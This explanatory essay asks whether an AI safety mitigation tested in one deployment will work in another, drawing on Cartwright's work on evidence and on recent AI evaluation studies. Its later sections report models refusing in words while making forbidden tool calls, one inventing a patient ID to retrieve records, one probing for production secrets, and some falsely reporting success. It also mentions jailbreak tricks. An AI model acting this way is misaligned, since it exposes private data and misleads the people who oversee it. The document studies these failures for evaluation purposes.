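# When a safety mitigation that worked in one AI deployment will work in another

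## Mitigations, tests and deployments

A safety mitigation is any measure that developers add to an artificial intelligence (AI) system to reduce the harm it does. Developers often test a mitigation in one product and then rely on that result in others without repeating the test. Whether the result is good evidence for another product depends on how the mitigation works and on what surrounds it in that product.

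Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions in English. A separate program checks every incoming message and outgoing answer, and blocks those it scores as harmful. In the company's tests, this program blocked most of the harmful requests and let nearly all the ordinary ones through. The company now wants to use it in an assistant that serves customers in several languages, runs on a newer model, and can look up accounts and send payments. The company must decide how much to rely on the old test results.

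A mitigation that works in one language may work less well in another, though the difference is perhaps smaller than one might expect. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) compared the answers of two models and found that mitigations worked slightly less well outside English, with every language within about 10–15% of the English result. On privacy, however, English answers were acceptable less often than answers in the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

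Separate filters of the kind the company wants to move may do worse. *SingGuard* (2026) tested several existing filters on two multilingual collections of prompts. It reported F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. Qwen3Guard scored 0.84 on a large set of translated prompts and 0.52 on toxic prompts that people had written in many languages. Both collections are multilingual, so language can't explain the whole drop. The paper also introduces a competing filter, so its comparison may be biased. The pattern of errors matters more to the company than these scores. In languages other than English, several filters flagged so little that they raised few false alarms but missed much of the harmful material, and their overall accuracy still looked good.

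Developers do move mitigations from one deployment to another. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) describes an assistant for older adults that combines a ready-made content filter from Microsoft with the developers' own rules on self-harm, medical advice, misinformation, abuse and privacy. The developers tried it with people aged 65 and over. They also want to serve people with cognitive impairment, but left that group for a later stage because it raises further safety questions.

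### What a deployment consists of

A model is the trained program that takes in text and produces text. Users rarely interact with it on its own. A deployment is the model as a company serves it, together with its system prompt, filters, tools, users and task. Mitigations can be applied to several of these parts.

Refusal training changes the model itself. After the main training, developers train the model further on harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and reward it for declining them. The result is stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so every deployment of the model includes it, but it may not work in all of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a harmful request got past such training because it was in a language uncommon in the training data, or merely because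 it was in the past tense.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a product's operator places before the user's first message. It might tell the model that the user is probably a teenager and instruct it not to offer a diagnosis. Operators can rewrite a system prompt in minutes without changing the model. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots with and without a teen-aware prompt, in 32,555 simulated conversations about mental health and related matters.

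A guardrail is a separate classifier or rule that checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. The company's filter is one. If a user asks how to track an ex-partner's phone, the guardrail can block the question before it reaches the model. If the question gets through and the model answers it, the guardrail can block the answer. Some writers also use the word for instructions in the system prompt, but those fail in different ways, so it helps to distinguish the two.

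An agent is a model that can act through tools. When a customer asks about a refund, a chatbot explains how to apply for one, while an agent looks up the order in the database and sends the money.

### How developers test

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring method that stay the same for every model. A safety benchmark might consist of 500 harmful requests, with each model scored by the share it refuses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares benchmarks to exams. Developers can train a model to do well on a particular benchmark, just as teachers can teach to the test.

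In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system produce harmful output in order to find its failures. A tester whose request for malware is refused might then ask for a scene in a novel where a character writes the malware. Unlike a benchmark, red-teaming can adapt to the system being tested.

The attack success rate is the share of red-team attempts that produce the harmful output. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that developers routinely use this number to claim that a mitigation has made a system safer. They also show that the rate depends heavily on how successes are counted. They put 160 supposedly harmful requests to the model Llama 2 7B Chat, without disguising them, and drew fifty replies to each at a setting that makes replies vary a lot. They counted a request as a success if any of the fifty replies complied,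 and got a rate of 83%. Chu and colleagues, who had drawn one reply per request, had reported 31% for the same model and requests. When a company compares its new product's rate with its old one's, the difference could easily come from how successes were counted.

### What "worked" means

A mitigation worked if there was less harm than there would have been without it. A low number of harmful outputs doesn't establish this. If the chatbot's customers only ask about opening hours, the number will be low with or without a guardrail. The number of blocked requests can also overstate the guardrail's effect. If it blocks 200 harmful requests a day, but the model would have refused 190 of them anyway, it prevents at most ten harmful answers a day.

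Whether a mitigation worked depends on what it is compared with. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students. Some practised with a plain chatbot built on the model GPT-4. Others used a version whose prompts included input from teachers and steered it towards giving hints instead of answers (a system-prompt mitigation, although the title refers to "guardrails"). A control group had only textbooks and notes. The plain chatbot raised practice results by 48% over the control group, and the hinting version raised them by 127% (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*). On a later exam without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot did 17% worse than the control group, and students who had used the hinting version did about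 as well as the control group.

The mitigation removed most of the harm to learning caused by the plain chatbot. Compared with no AI at all, however, it did not improve exam scores, despite very high practice scores. A school that already has the plain chatbot should therefore draw a different conclusion from the experiment than a school that has neither version.

The standard way of making such a comparison is the randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment and who goes into the control group. If patients chose for themselves, the ones who chose the treatment might differ from the rest in ways that affect their recovery. Cartwright (2021), in *Rigour versus the need for evidential diversity*, sets out why random assignment deals with this. For each person, let y be the outcome, and let x be 1 if the person gets the treatment and 0 if not. Let β be the difference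 that the treatment makes to that particular person, and let w stand for everything else that affects the outcome. Then

y = βx + w.

Nobody can observe β for a single person, who either had the treatment or did not. But if a coin toss settles x, then both w and β should be the same on average in the two groups. The average outcome in the treated group is the average of β plus the average of w, and in the control group it is the average of w alone. Subtract, and the average of β remains. This is the average treatment effect, and the trial has estimated it without anyone knowing what went into w. (The toss only balances the groups at the start. If something later happens to one group and not the other, the estimate can still go wrong.)

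The same algebra applies when the treatment is a guardrail and the outcome is harm. With AI, researchers can sometimes get closer to β because they can rerun the same moment with and without a change, whereas a clinic can't both treat and not treat a patient at the same time. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), researchers took simulated conversations that had begun to go wrong and continued each one twice, once unchanged and once with the chatbot's first worrying reply rewritten in a calmer form. After the calmer reply, the chatbot's next message scored as less concerning. The user was also simulated, so the result may not hold if the simulation was unrealistic.

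Neither design gives a result about anyone outside the study. In Cartwright's account, β includes the net effect of all the other factors that interact with the treatment, so its average describes the people studied, in their circumstances. A trial in Birmingham, Alabama supports a prediction about Birmingham, England only if the two populations are alike in the relevant ways, and the trial can't show that they are. Trials had gained great authority in public policy by the time Hardie and Cartwright (2012) responded to this reliance on them. Their *Evidence alone is not enough* presented a framework for asking what else a policymaker needs to know. Chouldechova and colleagues see the same inference from the cases studied to other cases in red-teaming. If 65% of patients in a trial survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one, the numbers are undisputed for that trial, but calling the new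 drug superior is a claim about other patients. An attack success rate likewise describes one set of attempts on one configuration of a system, and the claim that a mitigation makes the system safer goes beyond it.

### What changes from one deployment to the next

Three things can differ: the model, the users, and the task with its tools.

The model may be a newer version, one from another developer, or the same model after further training for a special purpose. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models underlie a great many products. This is somewhat reassuring because two products built on the same model will share much of its behaviour, though they will also share its faults.

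Users differ in language, age, expertise and intent, and also in how they carry on a conversation. In its runs without the teen-aware prompt, *SAFE-Teen* changed only how the simulated teenagers behaved. When they pushed back on an answer, failures to keep to safe limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10–12 percentage points in more than 80% of the chatbots.

The harm a system can do depends on its task and tools. In a chat, the harm usually comes from text that somebody still has to act on. An agent that can send payments can do the harm itself, and a guardrail that checks the conversation may not check the payments.

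In the company's case, all three change at once, so if the guardrail performs badly in the new assistant, the company will have trouble telling which change caused it.

### The evaluation gap

All this matters more because a system's performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world, according to Bengio and colleagues. They call this an "evaluation gap". Their report drew on more than 100 experts, some of them nominated by a group of over 30 countries and international organisations.

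They give several reasons. Many benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can often reach the right answer by a shortcut. Models that score well can also behave badly in use. In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic, and the models became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In another, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Testers cannot think of every way a system might fail, and models have become better at distinguishing a test from real use. CSET adds that some risks can't be tested directly, however good the techniques become. Nobody tests for biological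 risk by carrying out a biological attack, so evaluators measure a proxy, such as whether the model can supply the relevant information.

Most of this evidence concerns tests of what models can do and how they behave. Bengio and colleagues report that there is little evidence about how well mitigations work across the variety of real uses, which is a weaker claim than that mitigations fail. The evaluation gap gives the company with the guardrail a reason to doubt its old results, but doesn't show how much to doubt them. Discounting every test result by the same amount would underrate mitigations that lose only a little effectiveness between languages, and greatly overrate a filter that flags almost nothing once its users stop writing in English.

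## The argument from "it worked there" to "it will work here"

When the company's engineers say that their guardrail "works", they could be making any of the three claims that Cartwright (2010) separates in *Will this policy work for you?* A measure works somewhere if it made a difference where researchers studied it. It works in general if it makes that difference across a wide range of places. It will work for us if it will produce the result we want in our situation, when carried out the way we would actually do it.

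The company's tests showed that the guardrail blocked harmful messages in an English-language chatbot. "The guardrail blocks harmful messages" is a much broader claim, and the company's decision depends on a third, that the guardrail will reduce harm in the new assistant. These claims are easy to confuse. Cartwright found all three kinds in one sentence by the economists Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer, who wrote of "which programs work" (in general), "impact evaluations" (somewhere) and "reliable guidance" for organisations elsewhere (for us).

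Assuming that a programme will work here because it worked there can be an expensive mistake. In Mexico, the Progresa programme paid mothers who attended prenatal care and kept their children in school. A randomised trial supported it, and about thirty countries now have similar programmes. Cartwright reports that Santiago Levy, who founded Progresa, has said that such a programme will obviously fail in many of the places that want one, in some because people would have to visit clinics that don't exist.

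In *Knowing what we are talking about*, Cartwright (2013) calls the setting of the study "there" and the setting of intended use "here", and insists on distinguishing the two.

### What the argument needs

Cartwright and Hardie treat the step from there to here as a deductive argument, so that anyone who accepts the conclusion can see what they are relying on. Cartwright (2011), in *Predicting What Will Happen When We Act. What Counts for Warrant?*, gives it three premises:

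1. The measure plays a causal role there.
2. It plays a causal role here as well as there.
3. The support factors it needs are present here, for at least some individuals.

It follows that the measure will make a contribution here, for at least some individuals.

The equation y = βx + w from the previous section shows what both technical terms mean. A measure x plays a causal role in a place if it belongs in the equation that governs the outcome there. Support factors are the other things x needs to have its effect, and they make β differ from person to person. For example, a guardrail can block only messages that pass through it, so β is zero for a user whose messages take another route.

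A good trial supports the premise that the measure worked where it was tested, but doesn't by itself show that it will work elsewhere. If the trial finds an effect, the average of β there isn't zero, so the measure must have made a difference to someone. But a trial will find no effect if the measure helps some people and harms others equally, because the average is then zero.

The remaining premises need other kinds of evidence. Cartwright argues that we need a good deal of theory about how a measure produces its effect to judge whether it can play the same role here. We also need theory to identify the support factors, and then someone with local knowledge has to check whether they are present. Bodies such as the Cochrane Collaboration collect and grade trials, but nobody keeps a comparable store of these other kinds of evidence.

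Cartwright adds that a conclusion has no more warrant than its shakiest premise. It can have less when more than one premise is uncertain. Suppose the company is certain that the guardrail worked there, and gives each of the other two premises an independent 70% chance of being true. The chance that the whole argument is sound is then 49%. Repeating the English test with ten times as many messages would not raise that figure, because the test supports only the premise the company is already certain of.

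Even a sound argument of this form shows only that the measure will help some people here. Weinberger (2014), in a review of Cartwright and Hardie's book *Evidence-Based Policy*, points out that such a measure could still do more harm than good overall. A policymaker should establish at least that some people will benefit before adopting the measure, but that isn't enough to justify adopting it.

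Weinberger also objects that the boundary between the premises about "here" depends on how one chooses the variables. Suppose the company's filter recognises only English. One could say that it plays no causal role in Spanish conversations, or that it plays the same role everywhere but needs English messages as a support factor, which Spanish conversations lack. Both descriptions imply that the filter won't work in Spanish conversations, so the objection does little to weaken the argument as a checklist. It matters more when somebody has to decide how to describe the measure.

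### When a result there is relevant here

Neither the company's English result nor the new assistant's safety can explain the other. Cartwright concludes in *Evidence, External Validity and Explanatory Relevance* that when neither of two facts explains the other, one can be evidence for the other only if something helps to explain both.

A result in one deployment can support a prediction about another if the same claim helps explain both. Suppose the claim explains the result when combined with facts about the first deployment, and would explain the predicted outcome when combined with facts about the second. The result is then a reason to believe the claim, and the claim is a reason to expect the outcome, but only if the facts assumed about the second deployment are true. If they aren't, the result, however well established, has no bearing on the prediction. Cartwright gives the example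 of predicting the colour of a bird on a river. A thousand observations of white swans are useful if the bird is a swan, but worthless once you learn that it isn't.

Cartwright's account applies readily to the guardrail, although it is not about AI. In both deployments, the classifier might recognise harmful wording and stop the message. This can reduce harm in the new assistant only if the harm arrives as wording that the classifier can recognise, in a channel that it checks. If a customer's innocent-looking request leads the assistant to pay the wrong person, the English result is irrelevant to that harm, though it may still be relevant to requests for malware. Relevance therefore has to be judged separately for each kind of harm.

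In practice the company won't know whether the facts the argument assumes about its own deployment are true. Cartwright's rule is that we should consider a result no more likely to be relevant than those facts are to be true.

Some of Cartwright's theory of evidence is less convincing than the rest. In Cartwright (2013), *Evidence, Argument and Prediction*, a fact counts as evidence for a claim if it is a premise in a good argument for that claim, or in a good argument for one of that argument's premises. Weinberger offers a counterexample to the version in the book. The fact that a card is red is evidence that it is the queen of hearts, and if it is the queen of hearts then it is a queen, but the fact that it is red is not evidence that it is a queen. Weinberger adds that nothing Cartwright and Hardie say about moving results from place to place depends on this theory, which seems right.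 If anything, the example is another reason to check each link in a chain of premises before assuming that evidence for the first supports the conclusion.

### The same effects in a different mix

A measure may help some people and harm others, and the proportions may differ from place to place. To describe this, Cartwright divides a population into groups within which all the other causes of the outcome are the same. For each group, one compares the probability of the outcome among people who get the measure with its probability among people who don't. If K is the group, O the outcome and T the measure, these two probabilities are

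Prob(O/K&T) and Prob(O/K&–T),

where the stroke means "given" and –T means that the measure is absent. For a mitigation, O is harm, so the first number should be lower than the second. The effect in the whole population is the average of the differences within the groups, each weighted by the group's share of the population. A trial measures this average and by itself does not reveal the parts.

Here is an invented example. A mitigation makes a chatbot end any conversation that touches on a dangerous subject. Without it, 10% of conversations produce a harmful outcome, whoever the user is. Among ordinary users the mitigation cuts this to 2%, because they lose interest. Among users in crisis it raises the figure to 14%, because they have been cut off when they needed an answer. The overall rate depends on who uses the product:

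| Ordinary users | Users in crisis | Harm without the mitigation | Harm with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 3.2% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 11.6% |

In the top row, for instance, the rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 14% = 3.2%.

A developer who tests the mitigation in a general-purpose chatbot with the first mix will see harm fall by about two thirds. If the developer then adds it to a helpline with the last mix, harm will rise, even though the mitigation has the same effect on each kind of user in both places. All three premises of the argument are true, and so is its conclusion, since the mitigation helps some of the helpline's users. With the middle mix, the developer would find no effect in a trial and might wrongly conclude that the mitigation does nothing.

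The mitigation also leaves users in crisis worse off in the general-purpose chatbot, so its success there is less impressive than it first looks. If the developer could recognise these users and switch the mitigation off for them, the rate would be 2.8% in the chatbot and 8.4% in the helpline, which is better than leaving it on or off for everyone. Cartwright argues more generally that people who reuse a trial result often look for a population with the same mix of support factors as the one in the trial, when they should be trying to arrange a better mix.

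This assumes that somebody knows what the groups are. Cartwright sees a problem here for randomised trials. They are most useful when researchers know little about what else affects the outcome, because random assignment balances unknown causes too. But researchers who don't know what those causes are can't check whether the next population has the same ones. AI developers are somewhat better placed than most, since they can often use their logs to break down a result by language, topic or conversation length, though this only helps with divisions that somebody thinks to try.

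### Smaller classes in Tennessee and California

Cartwright and Hardie's best-known example of a result that did not hold elsewhere comes from a policy on class sizes. Seventy-nine schools in Tennessee took part in an experiment called STAR, which began in 1985. Researchers randomly assigned teachers and children entering kindergarten to a small class of 13–17 pupils, a regular class of 22–26, or a regular class with a full-time teacher's aide. The children stayed in the same type of class until the end of third grade, and those in small classes did better in every grade. The gains were two to three times as large for minority and inner-city children.

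California had the largest elementary classes in the country, with an average of 29 pupils, and its fourth graders had just tied for last place in reading among 39 states. In July 1996, six weeks before most schools reopened, the state passed a law that gave districts $650 for every pupil from kindergarten to third grade in a class of 20 or fewer. The program cost about $1 billion in the first year.

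*What We Have Learned About Class Size Reduction in California* (Bohrnstedt and Stecher, 2002), the state's official evaluation, reports that the number of teachers in these grades rose by 46% within three years, from 62,226 to 91,112. The share without full credentials rose from 1.8% before the reform to 12.5% in its second year. Schools with many poor children had the most trouble hiring. By 1998–99, 21.2% of teachers in the poorest group of schools lacked full credentials, compared with 4.3% in the richest. The state also needed about 18,000 new classrooms, so schools converted libraries, computer labs and special education rooms.

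Tennessee had avoided these problems because its experiment was small. It involved about 6,000 pupils, in schools that had space to spare, and the state had no shortage of qualified teachers. California's programme reached more than 150 times as many children in its first year, and so used up the very support factors that it needed. (A guardrail that refers doubtful cases to human reviewers could fail in the same way, if the reviewers coped with a pilot and the company then extended it to every product.)

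The evidence doesn't justify saying that the policy "failed in California", as Hardie and Cartwright do, or that it did not improve educational outcomes, as Cartwright does elsewhere. Bohrnstedt and Stecher call their results on achievement inconclusive. In 1998, 34% of third graders in small classes scored above the national median in reading, compared with 32% in larger classes. The gap was about three percentage points in mathematics and language. Stecher, McCaffrey and Bugliari (2003), in *The Relationship between Exposure to Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, estimate the early gains at 0.04 to 0.1 standard deviations. They report that the gains were similar to Tennessee's in the few cases they could compare directly, although minority children did not gain more than others.

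After that, nearly every class was small, which left no comparison group. The evaluators instead looked at schools where one year's intake had an extra year of small classes. Between the first two intakes, third-grade mathematics scores rose by 8.6 points in those schools and by 10.3 points in similar schools where nothing had changed. The extra year had no visible benefit, but this was a much weaker test than Tennessee's, which compared four years of small classes with none.

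Later work is more favorable to the reform. Gilraine, Macartney and McMillan (2020), in *Estimating the Direct and Indirect Effects of Major Education Reforms*, estimate that California's smaller classes had a large positive effect on test scores. They find an even larger indirect effect from children moving from private schools into public ones, which the Tennessee experiment was not designed to detect. Jepsen and Rivkin (2009) found that teachers' lack of full certification reduced the benefits of smaller classes, particularly in schools with many disadvantaged minority pupils. The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC, 2002) reported that pupils in Los Angeles gained little and that some may have done worse, while the next five largest districts gained more than the state as a whole.

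So missing support factors probably did weaken the policy's effect, as Cartwright and Hardie say, but they did not clearly cancel it. The argument requires only that the support factors be present for some individuals. That premise was strictly true in California, where seven in eight teachers in these grades still had full credentials. An official who had worked through the argument in 1996 could have concluded, correctly as far as anyone can tell, that smaller classes would help some children. The official would still not have known how much they would help, or whether they were worth a billion dollars a year.

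The measure was also different. California cut its classes from about 29 pupils to 20, and a class of 20 is closer to Tennessee's regular classes than to its small ones. Tennessee had not tested that reduction, so its results might not have carried over even if California had had plenty of teachers and classrooms.

### Counting successes

Some advocates of trials distrust theories about why a measure works. They would rather repeat the trial in as many different places as possible and trust the measure once it has succeeded in enough of them. Cartwright agrees that more trials help, especially varied ones, but doubts that counting them is enough.

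Bohrnstedt and Stecher cite a 1982 review in which 81% of more than 100 well-controlled comparisons favoured smaller classes. This gave California reason to expect some benefit, but no warning about teachers or classrooms. Bohrnstedt and Stecher also describe 15 low-performing schools in Austin, Texas, that reduced class sizes. Two improved dramatically and 13 stayed extremely low-performing. The two that improved had also brought in new curricula, health services and more parental involvement, and knowing this is much more useful to the next school than knowing that two in fifteen succeeded.

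*A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* (Cartwright, 2011) sets out what is needed to infer from a count of past successes that something will work in a new case. The successes must be numerous and varied, there must be reason to think that this kind of result carries over to new cases at all, and we must know how far it does. Sometimes these conditions are easy to meet. One good experiment on the charge of an electron is enough for all electrons. The Heimlich manoeuvre, which clears a blocked airway, works on almost anyone because it depends on structures that nearly all human bodies share. In both examples, our confidence comes mostly from knowing why the cases are alike, and very little from the number of trials.

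Official guidance often asks for similarity instead. The US Department of Education wanted successful trials in two or more typical school settings, including one similar to the reader's own. Cartwright objects that, coincidences aside, the average effect will be the same in two places only if every combination of support factors is equally common in both. People who need a trial seldom know enough to check whether this condition holds.

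Counting successes is enough when the cases tested are a fair sample of the cases one wants to know about. If the company runs 200 small English-language chatbots on the same model, picks 20 at random, and finds that the guardrail works in all of them, it can be fairly confident that the guardrail works in most of the others, even without a theory of why. It can't be confident about all of them, because even if the guardrail failed in 26 of the 200, a random sample of 20 would miss all 26 about one time in twenty. The company also learns almost nothing from the 20 successes about a multilingual assistant that sends payments, because no such assistant was among the 200.

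The obvious alternative is to run a trial in the new deployment. Cartwright accepts that this could be good evidence, but warns that the people in a trial are almost never representative of those who will later get the measure, and that the causes at work may have changed by then. The warning applies less to software than to schools, because the company could put a random tenth of the new assistant's conversations through the guardrail and compare them with the rest. That would give it a nearly ideal sample of its actual users. Time would still be a problem, since attackers learn, and rare but severe harms might not occur during the trial. To run the trial, the company would also have to launch the assistant with most of its conversations unprotected.

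## Causal role: from refusing in chat to acting as an agent

To avoid launching its new assistant with most conversations unprotected, the company has to judge beforehand which of its mitigations can work there. That means examining the argument's second premise, that a measure plays a causal role in the new deployment as well as the old one. The measures include the model's refusal training as well as the guardrail, and the training may well have stopped more harmful answers in the old chatbot. The new assistant can send payments, and whether refusal training can prevent a bad payment depends on how it prevented bad answers.

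### How a measure does its work

Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025), in *Does this policy work here?*, give a method for spelling out how a measure should lead to its result. You write down the chain of events between the two. Each link, where one event causes the next, is a causal step. For each step, you ask what the cause does to produce its effect (the activity) and what general principle the activity relies on (the tendency principle). A tendency principle describes what a cause tends to contribute where the principle holds, though other causes may outweigh that contribution.

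Their example is a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados. In one step of the chain, shops raise their prices and people buy fewer drinks. The higher price could make the drink a worse bargain or remind people of the health warnings that came with the tax. The first effect requires shoppers to notice the price and mind it more than they enjoy the drink. The second requires them to connect the price with the tax, remember the warnings and care about their health. A country that copied the tax without the warnings would lose the second effect, and a fall in sales in Barbados wouldn't show how much that loss would matter.

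This is why Cartwright and colleagues want detailed descriptions of activities, and say that words like "causing" are little help. "Makes the model safer" has the same defect. They don't discuss AI, but their method gives something like this for refusal training in a chatbot:

1. A user asks for something harmful.
2. The model recognises the request as one to decline.
3. It writes a refusal in place of the harmful text.
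4. The user, lacking the text, does less harm.

The activity in the third step is substitution. A chatbot gives one reply to a request, so when it refuses to give a bomb recipe, the refusal takes the place of the recipe. This is so obvious in chat that the step is easy to overlook.

An agent acts by writing a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its settings, such as the account number and amount for a payment. Software around the model reads the call and carries it out. The model can also write to the user in the same turn, so it can refuse in that message and still make the call. The refusal prevents a bad payment only if whatever led the model to refuse also kept it from making the call.

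### Refusing in words while acting

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested this on six frontier models in six regulated domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. For each domain they wrote seven scenarios in which a user tries to get forbidden data, sometimes with a trick such as asking the model to play a character, and two in which the user asks for permitted data. They varied the system prompt, the wording of the request and the rules in force, and ran each combination three times. This produced 17,420 usable data points, 13,533 of them from the scenarios involving forbidden data.

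Fixed code determined which calls were forbidden, so the result didn't depend on another model's judgement. In most domains, any call to a tool for accessing sensitive data counted as forbidden, because the tool's description labelled the data as sensitive. In pharmaceuticals and infrastructure, the code also checked the call's settings. A query for patient records counted, while a query for a summary of adverse events did not. A call counted as soon as the model attempted it.

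Cartagena and Teixeira recorded a "gap" when a model made a forbidden call but its final message refused the request and contained none of the personal data they had planted. In one case, the model told the user that it had to follow data protection protocols, while it queried the clinical database and exported a document. They tried to prevent gaps with a system prompt that told the model to check authorisation before calling any tool, and to explain itself instead of proceeding if a request seemed to break privacy rules. All six models still produced gaps with this prompt, 219 in total over roughly 4,500 runs. The model made one forbidden call in 167 of these and two in the other 52. Almost half came from the legal domain, where talk of privilege and confidentiality readily triggers refusals.

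That is only about 5% of runs, but the share among refusals matters more to anyone who relies on refusals as a sign of safety. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times, and in 211 of those runs (79%) it had also made a forbidden call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 7%. With the safety prompt, the share ranged from 1% to 31% across the six models.

In most failures, the model didn't refuse at all. With a neutral prompt, five of the six models made a forbidden call in 67–79% of the forbidden scenarios, while gaps made up only 4–21%.

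Switching from the least to the most favourable system prompt raised the share of runs without a forbidden call from 74% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 16% to 73% for GPT-5.2. A safety result for GPT-5.2 with one system prompt is therefore weak evidence about a product that uses a different one.

Some of this apparent safety came from models not using tools. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. DeepSeek V3.2 became safer when the prompt urged it to use tools because, for unexplained reasons, it then used them less. The company's assistant has to look up accounts and send payments, so it can't stay safe by not using tools.

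The tools in the study were mock-ups that returned all their data without a login, and calling them had no real consequences. Cartagena and Teixeira accept that the results are an upper bound on what a model would attempt in a system with such controls. They also judged the model's text only after all its tool calls had finished, so some of the 219 gaps may be cases where the model retrieved the data and then refused to share it because of what it contained. Such a refusal still keeps the data from the user, but it would be useless if the tool had already sent a payment.

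### Blocking and deterring

The same study tested rules enforced outside the model. A separate program checked each tool call against a list of what the user's role permitted. In one mode, the program only logged violations. In the other, it blocked forbidden calls, returned a denial to the model and masked personal data in the tools' output. Other runs did not use the program.

With a neutral prompt, enforcement reduced leaks in all six models, by 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 31 for GLM-4.7. A leak is a run in which the model attempted a forbidden call and personal data appeared in its text. But the share of runs in which the model attempted a forbidden call did not detectably change. The largest difference was 4.5 points, and the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 10–13 points. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that such rules catch forbidden actions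 but don't change the model's behaviour.

A rule can reduce harm by blocking a forbidden call or by deterring the model from attempting one. Deterrence relies on something like the principle, which Cartwright and colleagues use as an everyday example, that people avoid actions they expect to be punished for. Blocking requires only that the call passes through the program and that the program recognises it, whatever the model expects.

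The experiment was not a fair test of deterrence because nobody told the models about the rules. A model discovered them only when the program denied a call, and by then the run already counted as containing a forbidden attempt. A model that gave up at the first denial would have scored the same as one that kept trying. To detect deterrence, the researchers would have had to announce the rules in advance or count later attempts separately. They noticed that some models stopped after a denial while others tried different tools, and that in extreme cases a model reported success on a task the rules had blocked. They have not yet measured how often each happens.

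Announcing the rules could even lead to more unsafe attempts, if a model makes them because it expects something else to catch its mistakes. In one infrastructure run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the request as a jailbreak and resolved to follow proper security practice. It then tried to read four production secrets, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The rules blocked the attempt, but the model had only assumed they existed. A rough keyword search classed 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs as acknowledging a risk and acting anyway.

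If the company judged the rules by the number of forbidden attempts, it would conclude that they were useless, although they had cut leaks substantially. A blocking rule can keep working fairly well when the model changes, whereas a deterrent effect would have to be tested again on each new model. Blocking still depends on how good the rules are. GLM-4.7 leaked data in 57% of its runs with the neutral prompt across all three modes, so a fall of 31 points must have left many leaks.

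### The same request with and without tools

Every model in *Mind the GAP* had tools in every run, so the study can't show whether the models would have refused the same requests in a plain chat. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using 2,304 prompts in matched triples. Each triple presented the same request as an ordinary chat message, as a message to an agent with tools, and as a message to the same agent with added pressure, such as a claim to have override access. The 384 harmful triples covered finance, healthcare, education and law, and the rest were benign.

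The researchers used the content of tool calls to define 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health information or leaving the approval ticket field blank. Checks for these actions flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of the benign runs with tools, so false alarms can't account for much of the result.

Their main measure is what they call conditioned divergence. Let R be the set of harmful triples in which the model refused the chat version. For a tool setting m (ordinary or with pressure), the conditioned divergence is

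D(m) = (number of triples in R with an unsafe tool call in setting m) / (number of triples in R).

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, so its divergence was 52%. The table gives the results for the ordinary tool setting and for an experiment on the models' internals.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | Unsafe calls that stopped when researchers restored the refusal signal | Unsafe calls that became safe calls |
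|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 24% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 20% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 13% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 90% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 34% | 6% |

Some failures were blatant. A user asked Gemma to "quietly pull a patient's full record" without an access request. Gemma replied that it could not, cited privacy law and asked for the patient's ID. In the same turn, it called the record tool with an ID it had made up and set the call to include protected health information.

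Added pressure worsened the divergence in Qwen and Mistral but not in the other three models, so most of the problem existed without pressure. Safety instructions in the system prompt reduced the divergence in every model, but only to 39% in Qwen.

Dividing by the number of chat refusals stops a model from getting a better or worse score merely because it seldom refuses. But the measure counts only changes for the worse. It leaves out cases where a model answers a harmful request in chat but makes no unsafe call when it has tools. Command R failed to refuse a third of the harmful requests in chat, but made unsafe calls on only 11% of them with tools. Gemma and Mistral also made unsafe calls less often than they failed to refuse in chat. The result therefore shows that many chat refusals don't carry over to tool use, which is what matters for the causal role of refusal training. It doesn't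 show that tools made all five models more dangerous.

A model that avoids using a tool can still be unsafe. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave models a web page relevant to a harmful request and a tool for reading it. Mistral-7B used the tool on 8% of these requests but gave a harmful answer to 67%, mostly from what it had learned in training. An evaluation of an agent has to cover both its text and its actions.

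#### Restoring the refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it began its reply, averaged that activity separately over harmful and benign chat prompts, and took the difference between the two averages. A new prompt's refusal signal is how far it moves the model's activity in the direction of that difference.

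In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were available. When one unsafe run and one safe run were picked at random, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76–86% of the time. This fits the idea that tools weaken whatever produces refusals in chat.

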